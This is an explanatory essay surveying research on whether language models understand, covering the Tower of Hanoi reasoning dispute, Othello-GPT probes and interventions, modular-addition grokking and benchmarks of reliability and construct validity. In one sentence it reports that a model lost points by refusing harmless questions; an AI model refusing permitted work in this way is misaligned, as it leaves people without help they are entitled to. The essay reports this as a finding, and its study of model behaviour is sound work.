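A larger dispute began in June 2025 with Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that come in many sizes.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The solver may use a third peg but may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacks of blocks.

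The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. They did no better when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

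The Apple researchers had counted some impossible puzzles as failures. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. The researchers have since removed these puzzles, but they note that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river crossings. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That takes 197 trips but hardly any planning, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where the solver has to split pairs up.

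Lawsen also argued that the models had cut their answers short to save space. One model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop to keep the answer short. A move takes about 10 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a solution with 12 disks but not 13. Eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, though, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. The models also made wrong moves rather than just stopping early, and with eight disks the first typically came at around move 40. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, it still failed at about eight disks.

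When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they usually succeeded, although there were few trials. This suggests that they knew the method but had trouble carrying it out. However, the program is a standard textbook exercise, so they could have reproduced it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model using such tools to a student using software in an integration exam, where a right answer doesn't show the teacher what the student understands.

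### Small errors that add up

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) explain the collapse without assuming that reasoning breaks down. They gave three models an explicit rule for every move in a ten-disk puzzle and asked for the first c moves. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised list of moves would be wrong. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

They attribute this to the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. If it is slightly off, small errors build up over a long sequence, and the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong, q. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to:

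accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, the model gets the first 50 moves right 98% of the time, the first 100 moves 63% of the time and the first 200 moves 22% of the time. The noise rate stays the same, but the scores look like a sudden loss of ability.

The formula fitted the results well for most combinations of eight tasks and three models. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until Raju and Netrapalli specified which method the model should use. A good fit makes a collapse in accuracy weak evidence of a collapse in reasoning, though it doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause. Such errors would also explain why providing the method didn't help in Apple's experiment. If a model already has the method but fails in carrying it out, supplying the method again won't fix the problem.

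Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided long sequences by having a language model produce one move per call, using only the information needed for that move. The system repeated each call until one answer led by a set number of votes. It solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

Suppose each call is right 99% of the time and the wrong answers are all the same, which is the worst case for voting. Without voting, the system would have almost no chance of completing even 1,000 moves. If the winning answer needs a lead of four votes, the chance of a wrong move falls to about 1 in 96 million, and the system completes all million moves about 99% of the time.

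The success depended on the whole system, including the voting and the division into single moves, which the researchers set up in advance. It shows that the individual moves were not too hard, even for fairly small models, but not that a language model could plan the solution alone.

### Human standards

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers often judge language models by human standards without good reason, which they call anthropocentric bias. One form of this bias is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of competence. Besides task demands, they describe two things that can hide competence.

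A failure can result from too little computation rather than a lack of understanding. An experimental model had to decide whether someone needed larger jars because the jars or the glow sticks were too big. With the same weights, it favoured "jars" after a few internal processing steps and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Memorised answers can also cause failures. A small network had learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered with that method until further training removed them.

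The other form of the bias is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by whether it works on new cases. A general way of adding passes this test even if it would seem strange to a person, but a table of memorised sums fails, as does Claude's use of code numbers to find the middle colour.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they want experiments to decide whether a model has a given ability. One could object that people have to be the standard, because they are the only clear example of thinking with language. But if the definition of an ability includes how human brains implement it, no experiment could ever find that ability in a computer.

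Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther argued in 2024 for a stricter comparison, in which people and models take the same tests under the same conditions. They had earlier reported that three models judged sentences inaccurately and were biased towards answering "yes". Jennifer Hu and colleagues then made pairs of sentences from the same materials, compared the probabilities that models gave them, and found that the models agreed with people on key constructions.

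Someone who thinks models and people should be tested under identical conditions could reply that the models had an easier test, because researchers can't measure a person's probabilities directly. This is a serious problem for the claim that models judge grammar as well as people do. It matters less if the question is only whether a model has learned the grammar.

Testing people and models under the same conditions can also improve the models' results relative to people's. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people were better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more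 nested clauses than the people had been given.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of another double standard. Linguists often excuse people's mistakes as slips that don't reflect competence, but expect near-perfect scores from a model. A consistent tester would test people and models under matched conditions, and either make similar allowances for both or count the mistakes of both.

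### A test that a model could fairly fail

Taken too far, these arguments would excuse every failure, because a defender can always find some demand to blame. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a demand excuses a failure only if it lowers the score and is independent of the ability being tested. A tester can check the first condition by removing the demand, as Pi and colleagues did. For the second, the tester must decide what the ability includes before seeing the results. Otherwise sceptics can count recognising the ice cream as part of theory of mind while defenders call it a side issue.

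For the Tower of Hanoi, a fairer test would ask for one move from an unfamiliar position. Eight disks have 6,561 (3⁸) legal positions, and the shortest solution passes through only 256 of them, so a memorised solution would rarely help. A simple program can find the best move from any position. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only the Tower of Hanoi because every Hanoi puzzle has a solution.

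Suppose three disks all have to end up on the right-hand peg. The largest and smallest are on the left-hand peg, and the middle-sized one is already on the right. The best move is to move the middle-sized disk to the centre peg, because the largest disk has to go on the right-hand peg first. A solver who never moves a disk that has reached its destination will get this wrong.

The answer is a single move, so neither a length limit nor a build-up of errors could explain a failure. The tester could ask which disks are on each peg and which moves are legal, to check that the model had read the position and the rules correctly. The model should have as much room to reason as it needs, and people should get the same instructions and practice. Repeating the test with many positions would distinguish occasional slips from a consistent mistake. If a model answered the control questions correctly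 but kept leaving the middle-sized disk where it was, that would be good evidence that it did not understand how the disks depend on each other.

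## Can looking inside a model settle what it understands?

A test shows only what a model outputs. On a model-based account of understanding, the more direct evidence is inside the model, and mechanistic interpretability researchers look for it mainly with probes and interventions.

### Reading a network and changing it

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called activations, as the network processes an input. A probe is a separate program that researchers train to read a property from these numbers, such as whether the input mentions a bridge. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property.

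A network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Suppose a network's output is 3x₁, and a second activation, x₂, is 1 when the input mentions a bridge and 0 when it doesn't. A probe can detect these mentions perfectly by reading x₂, but changing x₂ from 1 to 0 has no effect on the output. Changing activations in this way is called intervention. If intervening on the activations that encode a property changes the output as changing the property itself should, the network uses them.

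In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz retell a story by the researcher Kenneth Li about a crow that hears two people call out their moves in the board game Othello. The crow can't see the board, but after many games it begins to call out legal moves. Someone then finds seeds on its perch, arranged like the discs on the board. This is like a successful probe, but the seeds could still be a by-product that the crow doesn't use to choose its moves. In the equivalent of a successful intervention, the person rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

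### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The story describes a real experiment. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows directly which squares are full, but not whose disc is on each one.

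Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares for each game, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. The researchers also trained a network on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. It still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have been repeating memorised games.

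They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, or about 13 per board. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong, or about one per board. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, a nonlinear probe might itself work out the board from traces of the moves. The same probes got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so training had at least made the board much easier to recover.

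The intervention gave stronger evidence. The researchers took a mid-game position and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They had to do this at several layers in a row, because later layers also use unedited information from earlier ones. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the layers' shared workspace to scratch paper, on which the network builds up its representation of the board while also using it.

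After the edit, the network's predictions closely matched the legal moves for the board with one disc changed. They averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Without the edit, they would have averaged 2.68. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Those boards could not have occurred in the network's training.

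Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the board. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Since the players alternate, the same pattern of activations means black on one turn and white on the next, which is why earlier linear probes failed. With the new labels, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. A linear probe has little capacity to work out the board on its own. The researchers could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position.

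The result also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they had learned similar features of the board.

### How good is a good probe score?

A probe's accuracy means little without knowing how much the input gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction anyone could make from the whole input. The useful figure is the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers:

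share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when a network received an unfamiliar kind of data. Most of that drop came from the data rather than from the network losing track of something. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered 78% of the gap between them before the change and 82% after it.

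Garg also rechecked four well-known claims that language models represent geography, truth, their users' characteristics, and the Othello board. Some held up, but the input text largely explained others.

### Many local rules

These experiments show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, but not how it computes one. Nanda and colleagues note that the network can't update the board one move at a time, as a person would, because a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

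OthelloGPT seems to rely on many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one from earlier research: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, count B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule ignores who held B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and other rules have to correct it. In one layer, Singh and colleagues could describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons fairly accurately with short rules of this kind.

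They tested these descriptions by switching off the neurons that were supposed to detect a particular pattern. Outside the centre of the board, the network's probability for the corresponding move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. In control cases, where a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened 0.76% of the time. The tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons work as described. But the probability usually stayed above that threshold, so the network must also have other ways of finding the move.

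A network that relies on a collection of local rules may still have a model of the game, because an ordinary computer program that checks for legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks. It matters more whether the rules together produce a complete board that the network can use for different purposes.

Othello-GPT may not always rely on its internal representation of the board to choose moves. In the second half of a game, it often finds the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can first read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler methods work when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves late in the game, so it apparently uses both the board representation and simpler methods.

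Vafa and colleagues also used their inductive bias probe, which checks how a model extends arbitrary labels to new cases, on Othello models. The models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. Someone who understood the position could use it to answer a new question, such as who has more discs, but these models generalised mostly according to what their original task required.

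*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) offers an explanation for why the network represents even the squares that don't affect which moves are legal at a given point in a game. Such a square may matter for predicting a later move, and the same weights process every turn, including turns on which that square matters. But these squares lack the direct training signal from the next move, so the network learns them less well, and probes read them less accurately than the others.

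### Concepts and facts in language models

Othello-GPT is a small network that does only one thing. Beckmann and Queloz combine the Othello findings with research on larger models to argue that language models can have three kinds of understanding, which they call conceptual, state-of-the-world and principled.

Conceptual understanding means connecting the different appearances of one thing. The main evidence comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts into features. One feature they found responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present.

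When researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model steered every conversation towards the bridge. When asked about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the feature can influence what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature ordinarily does, because activation that high never occurs in normal use. Sparse autoencoders have also produced features that were only statistical artefacts, so it is important to test each one by intervention.

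State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and updating them as the world changes. Some facts are fixed, such as the Golden Gate Bridge's location. Intervention experiments suggest that a model recalls these mainly in its multilayer perceptrons, the parts that process each word's information separately. Their weights can turn activity representing "Golden Gate Bridge" into activity representing "San Francisco". For facts that change, Beckmann and Queloz rely mainly on Othello-GPT, a model that tracks the board in games of Othello. They warn that tracking 64 squares in a game with complete information does not show that a model could track the wider world.

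### From memorised sums to a method

Principled understanding means replacing separate facts with a rule that generates them. The clearest example is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition in 2023. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 is 13 instead of 126. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, so a network could store all the answers.

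At first, this network memorised the answers to its training sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking". The jump happened consistently only when the training also penalised large weights, which favours a compact method over a long list of answers.

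The researchers worked out the method from the network's weights. The network treats each number as an angle. A full circle has 113 steps of about 3.19 degrees each, so 55 is about 175 degrees and 71 is about 226. Together they make about 401 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41 degrees, the angle for 13. To add the angles, the network combines their sines and cosines using standard formulas, such as:

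cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total. The right answer, 13, scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998. To separate them, the network repeats the calculation on circles where each step is larger. If a step were 40 times as large, 14 would score −0.61. The number 30 would score 0.99 on that circle, but it scores only 0.59 on the first one. The network adds up the scores from five circles, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

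The researchers also switched off parts of the network at different points in training. Removing the circle method showed how well the memorised answers worked alone, and removing everything else showed how well the circle method worked alone. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the circle method, and finally lost the memorised answers. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only in this last phase, after it had learned the method.

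This is strong evidence that a network can go from a table to a rule, but the rule is fixed once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding. They distinguish it from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle while solving an unfamiliar problem. Puzzles such as ARC are meant to test this ability.

### Several methods at once

Large models rarely solve a problem with a single mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that vary widely in quality, work in parallel, and can support or override each other. For example, when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the sum at about 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and a third computes that its last two digits are 95. The model combines these results to get 95.

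The model recalls facts in a similar way. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway in Claude 3.5 responds to the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the probability of several sports, including football. A second responds to Jordan's name, raises the probability of basketball and suppresses the alternatives. The first pathway would be of little use alone, but the correct answer doesn't show how much each pathway contributed.

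Less reliable mechanisms in a model can also override a sound one. Researchers found a circuit (a group of components that together carry out one calculation) that correctly processes the logical form of an argument. Other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument in which apples are "institutions" than one in which they are fruit. Such a model has a general method for logic, but a tester who finds that method still can't tell which arguments the model will judge correctly.

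People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can notice a shortcut and override it with a simpler and more general explanation, while language models seem to lack this kind of central control. They conclude that models have forms of understanding but do not deserve the trust we give a person who shows the same understanding. This comparison may overrate people, who also misjudge valid arguments with absurd content.

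Only some of the findings on large models concern changing states. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that counts the characters in a line and compares the count with the line's width to determine when to start a new line. The count is a simple hidden state that the model updates as it writes.

There is less evidence about whether models represent cause and effect. Anthropic researchers have traced circuits that Claude 3.5 uses for medical diagnosis, but a model could link symptoms to a disease without representing which one causes the other. To show that it represents the direction, researchers would have to reverse that direction inside the model and check that its answers about interventions changed accordingly. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may work differently.

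### When the inside and the answers disagree

Partway through training, the modular addition network had a working circle method but still got most new sums wrong, because its memorised answers interfered. It may already have understood modular addition on a model-based account, but it did not yet understand it on an ability-based one. The researchers knew both its scores and its mechanism, so further measurements of either kind would not settle whether it understood.

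Those who favour a model-based account have to decide whether a representation counts if the model doesn't use it. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports growing agreement that a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of whatever produced the data. By that definition, a successful probe could be enough. The definition that Chen and colleagues cite also requires the representation to guide behaviour, which has to be tested with an intervention. They ask whether this requirement brings in part of the ability-based account. If a representation counts only because of what it enables a system to do, the two accounts are more alike than they seem.

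A model may use a representation without understanding what it represents. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits to Othello-GPT's board show that the model uses its board representation to make predictions, but argues that calling this representation a world model does not establish understanding. Li declined to infer understanding from the crow story. The computer scientist Andrew Ng went further, citing the Othello work as support for the claim that language models build world models and cautiously connecting this to understanding. They can agree about the experiment and still differ over how much a system must be able to do with a world model before it understands that world.

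On a strict ability-based account, no internal mechanism can make a system understand or prevent it from understanding. Looking inside is still useful because testers often can't try every case. A test could cover all 12,769 modular sums, but not every possible Othello game. A tester who knows that a network adds by rotating angles has good reason to expect it to handle untested sums, as long as no other mechanism interferes.

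Internal evidence can also suggest where a model might fail. Othello-GPT's rule about A4, for example, doesn't depend on who held B4 and C4. A tester who knows this can pick games in which the rule gives the wrong owner for A4 and check whether the network's move is still legal.

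## Do understanding tests tell us anything other tests do not?

An understanding test is useful only if it reveals something we can't learn by giving a model real work. Models now prove open mathematical conjectures and finish long software tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists two results from this year: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, and a computer-checkable proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. It can seem pointless to ask whether a system that does such things understands numbers.

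Models also keep passing tests meant to expose a lack of understanding, such as the Winograd schemas and the first ARC puzzles. A sceptic can argue that if a pass shows understanding, the test was only a capability test that models had not yet passed, and that otherwise it is hard to see what anyone learns from a pass.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench, a recent example, has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and tricks of wording. The questions are meant to be ones that people with a high-school education answer better than the best models do. A question in this style might give the number of eggs a boy throws off a balcony each minute, then ask how many whole eggs are on the pavement after five minutes.

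People averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 41.7% according to an earlier version of the benchmark's page, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 76.4% according to a later one. In June 2026 Claude Fable took first place among models with 81.9%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) records 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 8. SimpleBench's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

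The human score is only a rough guide because it comes from 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people. Chance alone could easily move a score from such a small sample by five points in either direction, so neither 81.9% nor 86.6% clearly differs from the human score. Other human baselines are disputed too. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the 100% listed for people on ARC-AGI-2 should be about 53%.

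SimpleBench interpreted its early results as confirmation that memorised knowledge and approximate retrieval are not always enough to answer basic questions. Models have now reached the human average. That score can't show whether they rely less on memory or just use it better, so the sceptic is largely right about this test.

### Right once or right every time

One reply to the sceptic is that average scores hide unreliable performance on basic tasks. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 easy questions to test how consistently models answer such questions correctly. One task is to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill.

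Each model answered every question six times. If it was right c times, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Five right answers out of six give a chance of only 5/15, or 33%. The chances for the four questions in a family are then multiplied to give the chance that all 16 drawn answers are right. A model that always gets three of the questions right and the fourth wrong would score 75% on a single try and zero on this stricter measure.

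| Model | One try | Same question, four times | Four versions, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The best five models average about 86% on the strictest measure. Some of the drop is arithmetic, since 16 independent answers that are each right 97.8% of the time will all be right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than 70% because most of its mistakes are on a few questions that it gets wrong on nearly every try.

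The results don't show that models are less reliable than people. Four people answered each original question once, and none of them answered the variants. They were right 90.8% of the time, but Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of the four people got right. If people's mistakes were random slips, someone with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The questions are also not typical of everyday use, because the researchers kept only those that at least one leading model got wrong.

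### Understanding or reliability?

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the ability these questions require. One of their reasons is that nearly every model gets at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every family. This standard is easy to meet, since a solver with a one-in-five chance of getting each answer right would meet it in 97% of families.

The variants provide better evidence. A model that lacked an ability should fail most of the questions that require it. But among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any mistake had only one mistake in four questions. This looks more like unreliability than a missing concept.

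However, a narrow rule could produce the same pattern if it worked for three of the questions and not the fourth. Random slips would fall on different questions for different models, but the models often failed the same one. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three questions together accounted for 11. The variant might be harder to see, or the models might share a shortcut that fails on it. If the question involves a picture, a tester could check by describing the picture in words. A model that still failed would have some difficulty other than seeing the picture.

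An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to poor visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. The judge was one of the models in the study, but a second judge from another company gave almost the same share. More reasoning helped little with vision questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high rather than low effort, its strictest score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. A model that miscounts overlapping keys may still know what a key is and what counting is for. Claude Opus 5.5 also lost about four points by refusing harmless questions, which has even less to do with understanding.

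The mistakes that look most like a lack of understanding make up 8% of the wrong answers, or fewer than one in 100 answers overall. In these cases, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. People made such mistakes too. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

*Humanity's First Exam* is therefore mainly a test of reliability and vision. It still answers part of the sceptic's challenge, because it reveals weaknesses that would be hard to guess from a model's results in mathematics. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a more extreme case. On its 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops, three people averaged 96.1%, GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Newer models may do better, but someone who knew only Fable's reasoning and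 coding scores would not have expected this result.

### Does one score predict another?

The best practical argument for understanding tests is that they might predict how a model will do on tasks it hasn't been tested on. They add little if a broad score predicts the same thing. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined how strongly scores on different tasks correlate, using data from 4,395 models with public weights and 19 sets of questions, including one on causal judgement and a text version of the shell game.

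Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. Part of this is because larger models do better on most tasks, but the correlation was still 0.48 after Kearns controlled for size. A sceptic can therefore argue that the other tests already measure much of what any one test measures.

Kearns then looked for the abilities behind the scores by combining two existing methods. Psychologists use latent factor models, which treat each score as a mixture of a few hidden abilities plus measurement error, but leave out the size of the language model. Computer scientists use observational scaling laws, which also summarise many scores as a few abilities but don't account for measurement error, so a quirk in one test's format can be mistaken for an ability. In Kearns's "structured capabilities" model, size influences the abilities, and the abilities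 influence the scores with some error.

The method also allows for guessing. It assumes that a score s depends on ability θ as follows:

s = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here c is the score from guessing, β is the task's difficulty, and α is how sharply the score rises with ability. With two answer options, c is 0.5, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 75%.

With an ordinary latent factor model, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it partly tracked model size. With the new method, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. This suggests that a single overall score mixes at least two or three abilities. Kearns's comparison also shows that the split came mostly from the curve, because using the curve without any information about model size gave almost the same split.

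To test prediction, Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated the abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker models' results on the hidden task to predict the results of the top 20% of models. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 3.56 when predicting from size alone, 1.47 with observational scaling laws and 1.16 with the new method. The new method did best on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its advantage over observational scaling laws was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of that advantage came from a single task.

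A model's scores on other tasks predict its score on a hidden task much better than its size does, but they don't predict every task well. Errors were largest for a task about schedules and for "Web of lies", a puzzle about who is telling the truth, so separate tests of those skills probably add the most information. The data come from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025, and these relationships may differ in newer models.

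### Eighteen scales

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) make predictions for individual questions. They wrote 18 scales to rate what a question demands of a solver, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or working out what others think. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues (2025) suggest that a classic false-belief task might be at level 4 for reasoning about other minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

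GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot how often it succeeds on questions at each level, leaving out those that are more demanding on any other scale. Its ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

These profiles can explain why a model got a particular score, which an average does not show. A small DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easier version of OlymMATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of science questions. The scores are almost equal, but OlymMATH demands more reasoning and GPQA demands more scientific knowledge, so a developer would have to improve different things to raise each score.

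Zhou and colleagues also used the scales to check the construct validity of 20 benchmarks, meaning whether they measure what their makers say they do. Each benchmark had to cover a wide range of levels on what it was meant to measure and make low demands on everything else. None passed both checks. TimeQA, for example, is supposed to test reasoning about time, but only its demand for everyday knowledge varied enough. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but the result suggests that an understanding test called "causal reasoning" may also mostly measure something else.

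The researchers trained a simple program to estimate from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. They then measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. It did so 84% of the time on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. Using only the model's average accuracy would score 50%, the same as guessing, because it gives every question the same chance.

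A single difficulty rating for each question would be enough to beat chance, so the researchers also compared the scales with a stronger alternative, a language model they had trained on the text of the questions. The model matched the scales on familiar tasks but fell behind on new tasks, where it scored 79%, and further behind on new benchmarks. The scales therefore capture something that carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

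The 15 models in the study are old, and the most capable is OpenAI's o1. On new benchmarks, predictions lost the most accuracy for reasoning models like o1, and very few of the questions are at the top of the scales. The results support measuring separate abilities, as good understanding tests try to do. But they don't show that a test of, say, object permanence would predict anything that a few general scales miss.

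The volume scale also bears on *Humanity's First Exam*. This scale rates how long a task takes, because solvers fail more often at ten easy sums than at one, even though each sum is no harder. Requiring 16 correct answers in a row is fair if a company needs them, but it makes a model's grasp of each question look worse than it is.

### Do such tests speed up AI?

Some people who worry about the dangers of AI object to publishing these tests. A public benchmark gives developers a target, a way to compare training methods, and a high score to show investors. ImageNet did this for image recognition. Good understanding tests may be especially helpful to developers because they identify what a model is missing. Xie and Alanwar, for example, trained V-JEPA 2 to do better with hidden objects after their own test exposed this weakness. *Humanity's First Exam*, written entirely by Google employees,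 openly states the hope that it will encourage developers to make models more reliable.

Defenders reply that measuring an ability is different from improving it, and that people can't keep AI safe without knowing what it can do. If applied consistently, the objection would rule out almost any public test of what models can do. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of Zhou's co-authors, argues that predicting how a system will behave on unfamiliar tasks should help with safety, though the writer admits to being somewhat biased.

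The size of the effect is uncertain and probably varies a lot between tests. Kelly and colleagues took their categories from mistakes that people had already shared widely on social media, so developers could have learned of them without a benchmark. A test that revealed an unknown weakness and suggested a fix would help developers more. Its makers could publish the scores but keep the questions secret. The public would still learn how capable models are, but outsiders could not check the questions for mistakes.

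### When developers train on the test

When developers train a model on a test, a high score also becomes weaker evidence that the model can handle kinds of problem it hasn't practised, as Goodhart's law predicts. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) compares such training to cramming for an exam. V-JEPA 2's training with hidden coins, for example, carried over to people it had never seen, so the article's claim that optimising a model for a test makes it better only at that test is too strong as a general rule.

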